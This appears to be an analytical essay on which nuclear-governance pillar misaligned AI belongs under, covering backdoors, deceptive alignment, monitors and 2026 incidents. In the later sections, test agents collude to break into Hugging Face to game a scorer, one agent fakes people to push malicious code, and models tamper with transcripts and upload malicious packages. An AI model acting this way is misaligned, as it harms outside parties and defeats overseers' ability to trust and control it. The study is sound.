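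The reply is that evolution does not predict what the defender will do. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million carries a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. In a population of a billion, about ten will survive treatment and multiply because they already had the mutation. If the doctor adds a second drug, and resistance to it requires an unrelated and equally rare mutation, only about one bacterium in 10 million billion will have both mutations, so the infection will probably be cured.

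The second drug works because the two mutations arise independently and without foresight. An AI agent that understood its surroundings could look for a single weakness that defeats both defences, such as a password that controls both the sandbox and the monitor. It might succeed on its first attempt, after reading a description of the system. A virus also behaves the same way during a laboratory inspection as at any other time, whereas the European code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

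This reply is good but incomplete, because some AI models may adapt much as bacteria do. If a developer repeatedly penalises the bad behaviour that its monitor catches, training could favour whatever bad behaviour the monitor misses, even if the model never plans to hide anything. The code tells companies to describe the limits of their safety measures and gives a related example, which is that training on examples of undesirable behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. Doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them, and developers can likewise keep some tests and monitors out of training.

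The reply is also not enough to justify a fourth pillar. It distinguishes AI from microbes on the grounds that AI can anticipate the defences, but human thieves and spies can do that too, and security specialists already deal with them. Supporters of a fourth pillar therefore need to explain how a misaligned model differs from a human insider as well as from a microbe.

One difference is that an AI model is both the suspect and the valuable property. A nuclear plant can dismiss a technician it distrusts and keep the plutonium, but a company that wants its model's work has to keep using the model even if it suspects it. The company therefore needs to know what the model is inclined to do, as well as what it can reach. Security specialists have less experience with that problem, though intelligence services sometimes keep using agents they do not fully trust.

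### The price of another boundary

A fourth department would have to coordinate with each of the existing three, raising the number of boundaries between departments from three to six. Safety, security and safeguards already conflict over access to nuclear material. Each new boundary would need rules about who leads, who may see the evidence and who pays.

Suppose a company finds a copy of its model's weights on a stranger's server. A hacker may have stolen them, an employee may have uploaded them by mistake, or the model may have copied itself. With four pillars, people could start by arguing over which pillar the incident falls under. The European code avoids part of that argument by giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an intruder or the model itself took the weights.

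Nuclear incidents are often hard to classify as well. Hiroshima for Global Peace reports that the IAEA's database held 3,068 confirmed incidents at the end of 2016. Of these, 270 involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use, and 1,894 did not. For the other 904, the agency lacked enough information to tell. If almost a third of AI incidents were similarly unclear, waiting to classify them before acting would be dangerous. Departments could agree to respond jointly and determine the cause later, but they gain less from being separate the more they work jointly.

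A fourth department might also make the others less careful. Unintended goals can start in a company's reward system, but a safety engineer may stop looking for them there if colleagues in another department are responsible for them. Security staff might assume that somebody else is watching the model. A safety case for the coding model would then need contributions from people who had each examined only part of the model.

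The main benefit of a separate department would be independence. Its staff would have their own budget, and their careers would depend on finding misaligned models rather than on launching products or keeping intruders out. This matters because tests of a model's tendencies are slow and often inconclusive, so a busy department might drop them first. But some of this independence is possible without a separate department. Under the European code, the executive who supports and monitors a company's risk management should not also run research or product development. A regulator could similarly give a specialist team in any department a protected budget and the right to report to the head of the agency.

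Containment and halting would benefit less from separation. Largely the same barriers stop a thief from getting in and a model from getting out, so two departments would often manage the same equipment. Every handover between departments would delay a halt. The September incident involved an ordinary configuration error, a model that exploited it and a security response, so three departments could each have claimed the case. Even within one company, it took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

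## The view that the three-way division should not be carried over to AI

Some critics would stop sorting incidents by cause, arguing that defenders have much the same work to do whether a person or an AI system is behind an attack. Departments would then have less reason to argue over who should handle an incident. Other critics object to the nuclear model itself. States built it around a scarce material with few uses, while AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads as easily as any other software.

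### The same work for misuse and misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) The other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all included misuse and misalignment as separate types.

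Ngo's argument depends on the change from tools to agents. A criminal who uses AI as a tool has to direct each step. With an agent, the criminal can give one instruction and leave the agent to plan and carry out the attack. A misaligned agent might do the same things without the instruction. Defenders would see almost identical events in both cases except at the very beginning, and Ngo doubts that the beginning is the best basis for classifying threats.

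Much of the equipment a company would use to monitor users' requests for misuse would also let it monitor the model's actions for misalignment, because the same log records both.

Ngo also compares backdoors with deceptive alignment. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone plants in a model. For example, a secret phrase could make the model write insecure code. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue a different aim. In both cases, testers have to look for rare inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. A backdoor may be easier to find, because somebody chose the phrase and may have left it in the training data. A deceptively aligned model might respond to any convincing sign that nobody is watching.

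A jailbreak is an input, usually from a person, that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. One AI system could also send another a harmful message hidden in ordinary-looking text. A model that resists such inputs is safer whether they come from a person or another AI system. With a hidden message, though, the company also has to find the sender, which may be another of its own models.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat misuse and misalignment as separate problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* classifies risks partly by who has the bad intent, because measures against bad people and bad AI systems "vary significantly". Against misuse, the researchers try to keep dangerous abilities from the wrong people by protecting the model's weights and restricting some models to vetted users. Against misalignment, they begin by trying to train a model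 with the right goals, which would not stop someone from stealing the weights. In case the training fails, they also restrict and monitor the model, much as they do users. Ngo's argument fits these restrictions and monitoring much better than it fits the training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to give a terrorist accurate instructions, unless separate training stops it from giving harmful answers. A model that lets developers change its goals is easier to repair, but a dictator who took over the company could also change them.

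Preventing mistakes can also conflict with preventing deception. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), greater awareness of its situation may help a misaligned model scheme against its overseers. One team could manage these conflicts, perhaps better than two, but it would have to keep track of which danger it was trying to reduce.

On governance, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are closer to Ngo. They expect independent risk assessments, clear liability, compulsory safety cases and customer identity checks to reduce both risks, or at least not to reduce one by increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights may be an exception, because it lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and keeps powerful AI from concentrating in a few hands.

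### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo finally compares a rogue AI system that seizes power with a small group of people who use AI to do so. Ngo thinks the size of the actor often matters more to governments than whether it is human. If the main danger is terrorists building bioweapons, governments have a reason to oppose publishing powerful models, but if the main danger is military programmes, which will have the models anyway, publication might help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one with a million users or one deployed throughout a major military.

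Ngo therefore proposes focusing on "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. Either the people or the AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which. Ngo argues that who is in charge makes no difference for most technical and governance work.

This idea is useful when people and AI systems act together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Investigators could spend weeks establishing who had approached whom, when the urgent task is to cut off both. The idea also covers a chief executive who orders the company's models to help overthrow a government. Ordinary access controls would do little to stop this, because the executive has permission to use the models.

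But misaligned coalitions are only part of what the nuclear pillars would have to cover. The coding model that aims only to pass its tests belongs to no coalition and is not trying to seize power. The same is true of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Somebody would still have to prevent these failures, so a separate safety function would probably still be needed. Ngo also sorts coalitions by scale, from small groups to large institutions, which reintroduces something close to the nuclear boundary between security and safeguards.

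### Liability, diplomacy and repair

Victims of an AI disaster might not need to know who led it in order to claim compensation. Hatz describes research on nuclear liability rules, which often direct claims to the plant's operator, limit total liability and require insurance or a government guarantee. Under such rules, a farmer with contaminated land can claim from the operator without proving which supplier or worker was at fault. A similar rule for AI would suit Ngo's approach, although legislators would have to decide who counts as the operator of a stolen copy of an AI. Criminal courts would still need to know the cause, because prosecutors would have to show whether managers had ordered an attack, ignored warnings or not foreseen it.

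Diplomats would need to know the cause sooner. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to recommend a response. Disconnecting infected computers would make sense whoever had started such an attack, but the case for retaliation would depend on the cause. If a foreign government had sent the agents, Washington might threaten it. If the agents had escaped from a laboratory in that country, the two governments would need each other's help to shut them down, and a threat could make cooperation much harder.

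The cause matters most for repair. Suppose a bank discovers that its AI agent is sending customers' data abroad. If an employee told it to, the bank can dismiss the employee and may be able to keep the agent. If someone planted a backdoor, the developer has to find the corrupted training data and check what else that person touched. If the agent developed the aim in ordinary training, there is no culprit to remove, every copy is suspect, and the next model may have the same fault unless the developer changes the training. A team that knew only that a misaligned coalition had taken the data could stop the leak but would not know how to prevent another.

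The pillars sort harms by who or what starts them, so asking which one should cover misaligned AI would be pointless if leadership never mattered. But leadership does matter for diplomacy and repair, so Ngo's argument supports a more modest change. One team could monitor models and users together, stop whatever looked dangerous, and leave investigators to establish the cause afterwards.

### Is AI too general for the nuclear model?

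Several heads of AI companies have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, object that the two technologies differ in three ways:

- **Range of uses.** Nuclear energy supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, and people can download and modify many advanced models.
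- **Control of inputs.** Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but smuggling and better algorithms already weaken controls on them, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.
- **Strategic value.** A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. With AI, as with engines or electricity, the advantage depends on how good the technology is.

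They acknowledge that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would weaken the third point, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Later evidence supports their view on inputs. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aim to keep them from taking those steps. There may be no comparable step that a dangerous AI project needs and a harmless one doesn't.

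Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies that manage widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also mention the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Existing authorities regulate many of the areas where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Horowitz and Kahn want those authorities to update their rules and agree standards for AI, instead of spending time on a nuclear-style agency.

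Their objections apply mainly to safeguards and export controls, where copying already defeats material accounting. They are much weaker against the view that misaligned AI is a safety problem. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, which is close to what affirmative safety would require of AI developers. International aviation rules also treat safety separately from security against hijackers and bombers, so a government that copied them would still have to decide whether misaligned AI belonged under safety or security.

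Regulation by sector has its own weakness. If thousands of banks and hospitals use one model and it develops an unintended goal, the banking regulator sees only what happens in banks, so someone also has to examine the developer. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that nationally enforced standards are less viable when countries are racing one another. It instead favours non-proliferation combined with rules on how states use AI, though this may work less well than it has for nuclear weapons.

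If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a government should be wary of assigning misaligned AI to safeguards. That would change the answer to which pillar misaligned AI belongs in, but the question is still worth asking.

### Preparing for models that nobody can keep contained

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts attitudes to AI on two axes: how seriously people take its power to transform society, and how seriously they take obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving organisations. Many AI chief executives take that power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The paper puts some of the industry's strongest critics in the same quadrant because they also concentrate on how fast AI improves. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

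Work in the "missing" quadrant involves taking both the technology and the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so the group wants to know how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on such questions.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so governments should have defences that still work when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands. Alignment would be one part of a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A water company with fewer weaknesses is safer from both a criminal with an AI tool and a misaligned agent, without having to tell them apart.

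Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but it has begun to attract money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", though committing money does not by itself make water companies harder to attack.

Resilience also has some precedent in nuclear governance, because the IAEA's definition of safety includes limiting the consequences of accidents. With AI, however, much of this work would fall to utilities, hospitals and other organisations that did not build the AI.

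How much resilience can help depends on how powerful AI becomes, and how suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the tendency to treat AI like a separate species. They and Bommasani now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think resilience would not help if a company released a model with the goal of disempowering humanity and enough power to do it, because social arrangements would have little influence on the outcome. They think resilience matters much more if the danger builds up gradually, through one disruption after another.

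On this view, the choice of pillar matters less because some of the best defences work whatever the cause. It still matters somewhat, because Kapoor and colleagues still want alignment as one of the defences, and somebody has to be responsible for it.

### What a failed comparison can teach

Hatz answers critics who dismiss the nuclear comparison because AI is so different from nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and policy publications for works that explicitly drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and selected 43. These covered the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The main finding is that researchers often use the comparison in ways that do not require the technologies to be alike.

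Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear policy. One group adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because their rivals could attack the infrastructure it would require. Others use nuclear history to get radical proposals taken seriously. After the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but researchers cite it when they propose international control of AI.

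The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the plan failed. An AI agreement could fail for a similar reason. One of the studies Hatz reviewed concludes that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead.

Hatz argues that lessons of this kind come from the differences between AI and nuclear technology. For example, researchers proposed monitoring chips partly because arms-control methods work poorly on software. When a nuclear method fails for AI, the failure can show what a new scheme needs to provide.

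The same approach is useful for misaligned AI. Where material accounting fails, an agency would need another way to trace copies of a model, and where the two-person rule fails, it would need reviewers that make different mistakes from one another. It would also need a way to find out what a model is trying to do, which no nuclear pillar can supply. Rost warns that an "IAEA for AI" that does not deal with such differences would copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on.

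The review probably makes the comparison look more productive than it is, because Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. Someone who thought the comparison futile would have had little reason to write such a work. A failed comparison can also show that a method is missing without showing how to develop it. Partly for these reasons, many of the researchers Hatz reviewed advise against copying any single institution, and several would combine functions from the IAEA, the aviation organisation and others. A government that followed their advice would still have to decide which of those functions should deal with a model with unintended goals.

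## Does intent decide the category? The 2026 test incidents

Specialists usually distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intended harm. Misaligned AI is hard to place partly because people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything. They had few real cases to argue over until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that AI models had attacked real organisations during tests. Each then had to explain what kind of event it was.

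### Malice and direction

In 2010 Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet tried to clear up the confusion between "safety" and "security", terms that different industries use in incompatible ways. They sorted risks by whether the harm is accidental or malicious, and by whether the surroundings harm the system or the system harms its surroundings. All four combinations can occur at a nuclear plant.

| | Accidental | Malicious |
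|---|---|---|
| The surroundings harm the system | A flood disables the backup generators | A hacker shuts down the plant's computers |
| The system harms its surroundings | A valve sticks and the plant leaks radiation | A saboteur makes the plant leak radiation |

Nearly everyone calls the sticking valve a safety problem and the hacker a security problem. The other two cases cause the confusion. Someone who classifies problems by whether someone meant harm puts the flood under safety, but someone who defines security as protecting the system from the outside world puts the flood under security.

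A misaligned AI system that attacks a stranger's computers belongs in the bottom row, at least for its developer. The stranger is attacked from outside and so has a security problem whatever the motive. The column is harder to choose. The harm is accidental if the unintended goal is only a design defect, but it looks closer to malicious if the system knows that nobody has permitted the attack and carries on.

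An act can be malicious without spite, as when a thief robs a bank he has nothing against. The IAEA's definition of security requires only a criminal or "intentional unauthorized" act. So it matters more whether a model meant to do what it did and knew it had no permission than whether it wished anyone ill.

### Attacks on real organisations

All the incidents happened while testers were measuring how well models can hack. In a typical test, a model must break into a practice target and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To see what the models could do, the testers had switched off or reduced the protections that normally stop people from using them for hacking. The models were therefore supposed to attack computers, and the problem was whose computers they attacked.

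The largest attack, on Hugging Face, came out of OpenAI's tests in July. The models had no direct internet access, and agents working on separate tasks were supposed to have no contact with one another, but they got round both restrictions. Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

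The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any check of those records, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

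OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its role on 21 July. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) had described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and called the incident a "warning shot".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access open so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

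In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mistakes in some prompts led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

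AISI called this "a serious security incident" (Out-Law, *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*). That term describes the breach without establishing the agent's motive. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), refers carefully to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations".

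OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases in July and a fourth in August, after which it scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic describes the cases as follows:

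- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
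- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down. It went looking for the target and broke into unrelated systems, then recognised a real company and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up. The command for ending the task did not work, and the model broke into a stranger's machine.

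The table compares the six cases. "Belief" here means what a model's reasoning and answers treated as true, which need not involve consciousness.

| Case | Test conditions | Apparent belief about the target | Label | Who heard about it from the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No direct internet access; many impossible tasks | Real, and "potentially outside intended scope" | "Unprecedented cyber incident", later misaligned actions | Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, owners of other services |
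| AISI, mostly Mythos 5 | Internet open on purpose; some faulty prompts | Unclear | "Serious security incident" | GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, its affected users and others |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Internet open by mistake | Simulated, with moments of doubt | Closer to operational failure, later biased reasoning and recklessness | The affected company and PyPI |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Internet open by mistake; target shared a real company's name | Real, but part of the exercise | Closer to operational failure, later recklessness | The affected company |
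| Anthropic, research model | Internet open by mistake; target disappeared | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Closer to operational failure, later biased reasoning | The affected organisation |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Internet open by mistake; no working way to quit | Part of the exercise | Less worrying than the other three, on a preliminary assessment | The affected party |

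Hugging Face had detected its intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI contacted it, but the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

### Three explanations in six weeks

In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that whatever they found was part of the simulation. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting. But it thought the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

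The second account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), came a month later. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

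On 9 September Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned and identified the two problems as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also admitted that its July account had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. The encouraging example had become weaker too, because when researchers replayed the research model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

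In July, Anthropic cited the misconfiguration to explain both how the models had reached real systems and why they had attacked them. By September, it cited the misconfiguration only to explain how they had reached those systems, though it still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It found no goals beyond the assigned task in these cases and no attempt to evade oversight, and it did not portray the models as saboteurs. It regarded the behaviour as a more severe form of failures it had seen before.

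These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, though the later ones are less flattering to the company. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. AISI also plans to review its own case with METR.

### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

The September account relied heavily on replays, in which researchers cut a transcript at a chosen moment, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue. If the model had attacked a real system because of an honest mistake, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did in the replay.

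Mythos 5 had been able to recognise the evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% of them as such. Early in the run, it had noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

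The researchers then strengthened the signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

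This pattern would be strange for an honest mistake, because doubt made so little difference, and for sabotage, because a saboteur would not have stopped on learning that the damage was real. Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it was already in the middle of acting. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

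Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It plainly intended to enter a real company's system, but it assumed that it was allowed to and seldom questioned the assumption. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real company, the model agreed in 89% of its answers, and in 75% it also said that it had authority to enter the system. When asked who had given it that authority, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference in the replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was reading rather than attacking. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

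Replays are an imperfect guide because the model continues from a history of harmful actions that the researchers did not replay, and because Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

The Hugging Face agents' actions are harder to explain as an honest mistake. METR found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI quotes one agent that reasoned "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued, though an employee who broke into another company on a colleague's word would not have much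 of a defence.

Some agents refused, including one that wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack. Agents running on the same model behaved differently, so anyone who wanted to classify the incident by intent would have to decide whose intent counted. METR's percentages are approximate, because it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

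### Goals picked up in training

Defenders of the safety view can accept that a model acted intentionally and still argue that the incident began with a design defect if training produced the intention by mistake. Several experiments suggest that training can give a model aims nobody chose.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, without any safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. A model whose only goal was to help its users would have no reason to side with the grader, but versions from later in training did so more than earlier ones.

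Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme version by training a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to do so. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of the company's public models.

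The Hugging Face agents fit this picture quite well, since they spent days trying to satisfy a grader they had mostly imagined. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

The link is weaker for Anthropic's cases. In August the company suspected that flaws in its training environments were partly responsible. In September it reported that it had found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and that such reasoning had not become more common during reinforcement learning. The training environments did not seem to reward it directly.

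Even a complete explanation of where a model's goal came from would not make every resulting harm an accident. When a technician steals uranium to pay off gambling debts, security specialists still call it theft, even though the debts explain the motive and perhaps the plant should have noticed them. Developers can use a goal's history to work out what to repair, but whether a particular attack was intentional depends on what the model was aiming at and what it knew when it attacked.

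### Recklessness

Criminal law has terms for conduct between accident and malice. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind. People act purposely if they aim at a harm, and knowingly if they are practically certain they will cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they overlook such a risk when they should have noticed it.

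Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely, for a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Mythos 5's upload to PyPI fits the legal sense better than the other cases do. The model raised the possibility of a real attack and went ahead, and in the replays it often did so even when the possibility was much more obvious. Anthropic also called the model's assessment negligent, because the model never ran systematic tests of whether the internet was real.

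Negligence better describes the early version of Opus 4.6, because only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated party, and it had tried hard to quit. The research model at least investigated, although its reading of the evidence was biased. Opus 4.7 falls between negligence and recklessness, depending on whether it ever noticed that it might lack permission.

"Reckless" is too mild for many of the Hugging Face agents. They recognised that the company was real and had nothing to do with their task, and they broke into it anyway. That is knowledge in the code's sense, and the break-in would be an intentional unauthorised act if the definition of security did not assume a human wrongdoer. The damage to Hugging Face was intentional even though it was a means of passing a test, just as a burglar intentionally breaks a window to reach the jewellery.

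The AISI case, in which the agent invented people to deceive a maintainer, could fall almost anywhere on the scale. The deception was purposeful conduct if the agent thought the maintainer was real, but closer to bluffing in a card game if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

Recklessness describes some of these incidents better than "accident" or "malice", but it would not work as a single category for misaligned AI. It also does not clearly fit the nuclear scheme. A reactor operator who knowingly skips a cooling test to finish a shift early has committed an intentional unauthorised act, yet a regulator would usually treat it as a failure of safety. The term is useful because investigators can recognise recklessness without showing that a model wanted anyone to suffer, though they do have to show that it noticed the risk.

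### What evidence of intent would look like

Concealment from people would be strong evidence, because an agent that hides an action presumably expects someone to object. Anthropic found none in its four cases. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records showed a clear interest in tampering with their own work transcripts, and about 7% altered them in small ways. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, never humans. The AISI agent that edited its activity after a public challenge came closer to hiding something from people, so it is more important to find out whether it thought they were real.

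Investigators can also test whether a model stops when it is allowed to. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that it had been under pressure to finish and had no separate interest in other people's computers. A model that could stop without penalty but still attacked a target it knew was real would be much harder to excuse.

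A third sign would be work on something other than the assigned task. According to OpenAI, some of the Hugging Face agents stopped focusing on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how to cheat. This goes beyond overzealous work on an assigned task, though the group still aimed to beat the test. The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the setting. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

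A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise, so its answers depended partly on the stated audience. Tools for examining the model's internal activity found hints of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as simulated.

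New tests have a similar problem. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test cannot show whether they would have been reckless with a real company. Researchers could make the simulation more convincing, but they can hardly test a model's intent on real people who have no part in the research.

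AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert, without knowing what the agent believed. Anthropic published its third account more than six weeks after finding the first cases, and that account still left open whether Mythos 5 had really believed it was in a simulation.

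## Does the hazard respond to the defences?

A company can ask whether a model's behaviour depends on the defences around it without knowing what the model intended. For example, it can ask whether the model acts the same way when the monitor is off, and whether it tries another route when engineers block one. The answers are obvious for plutonium or a faulty valve but uncertain for a misaligned model, and they affect the calculations that safety engineers use to decide how much protection is enough.

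Safety engineers estimate how often each protection fails and combine the figures. The simplest versions of this method assume that faults occur independently of where the protection is weak, although engineers do not have to assume that everyone means well. Three small calculations, with invented numbers, show how much the result depends on the assumption of independence.

### Barriers that fail together

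Suppose a coding agent works behind three barriers: a restricted network, an automatic monitor and a program that checks its code before release. Each fails to stop a harmful action 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 1 time in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

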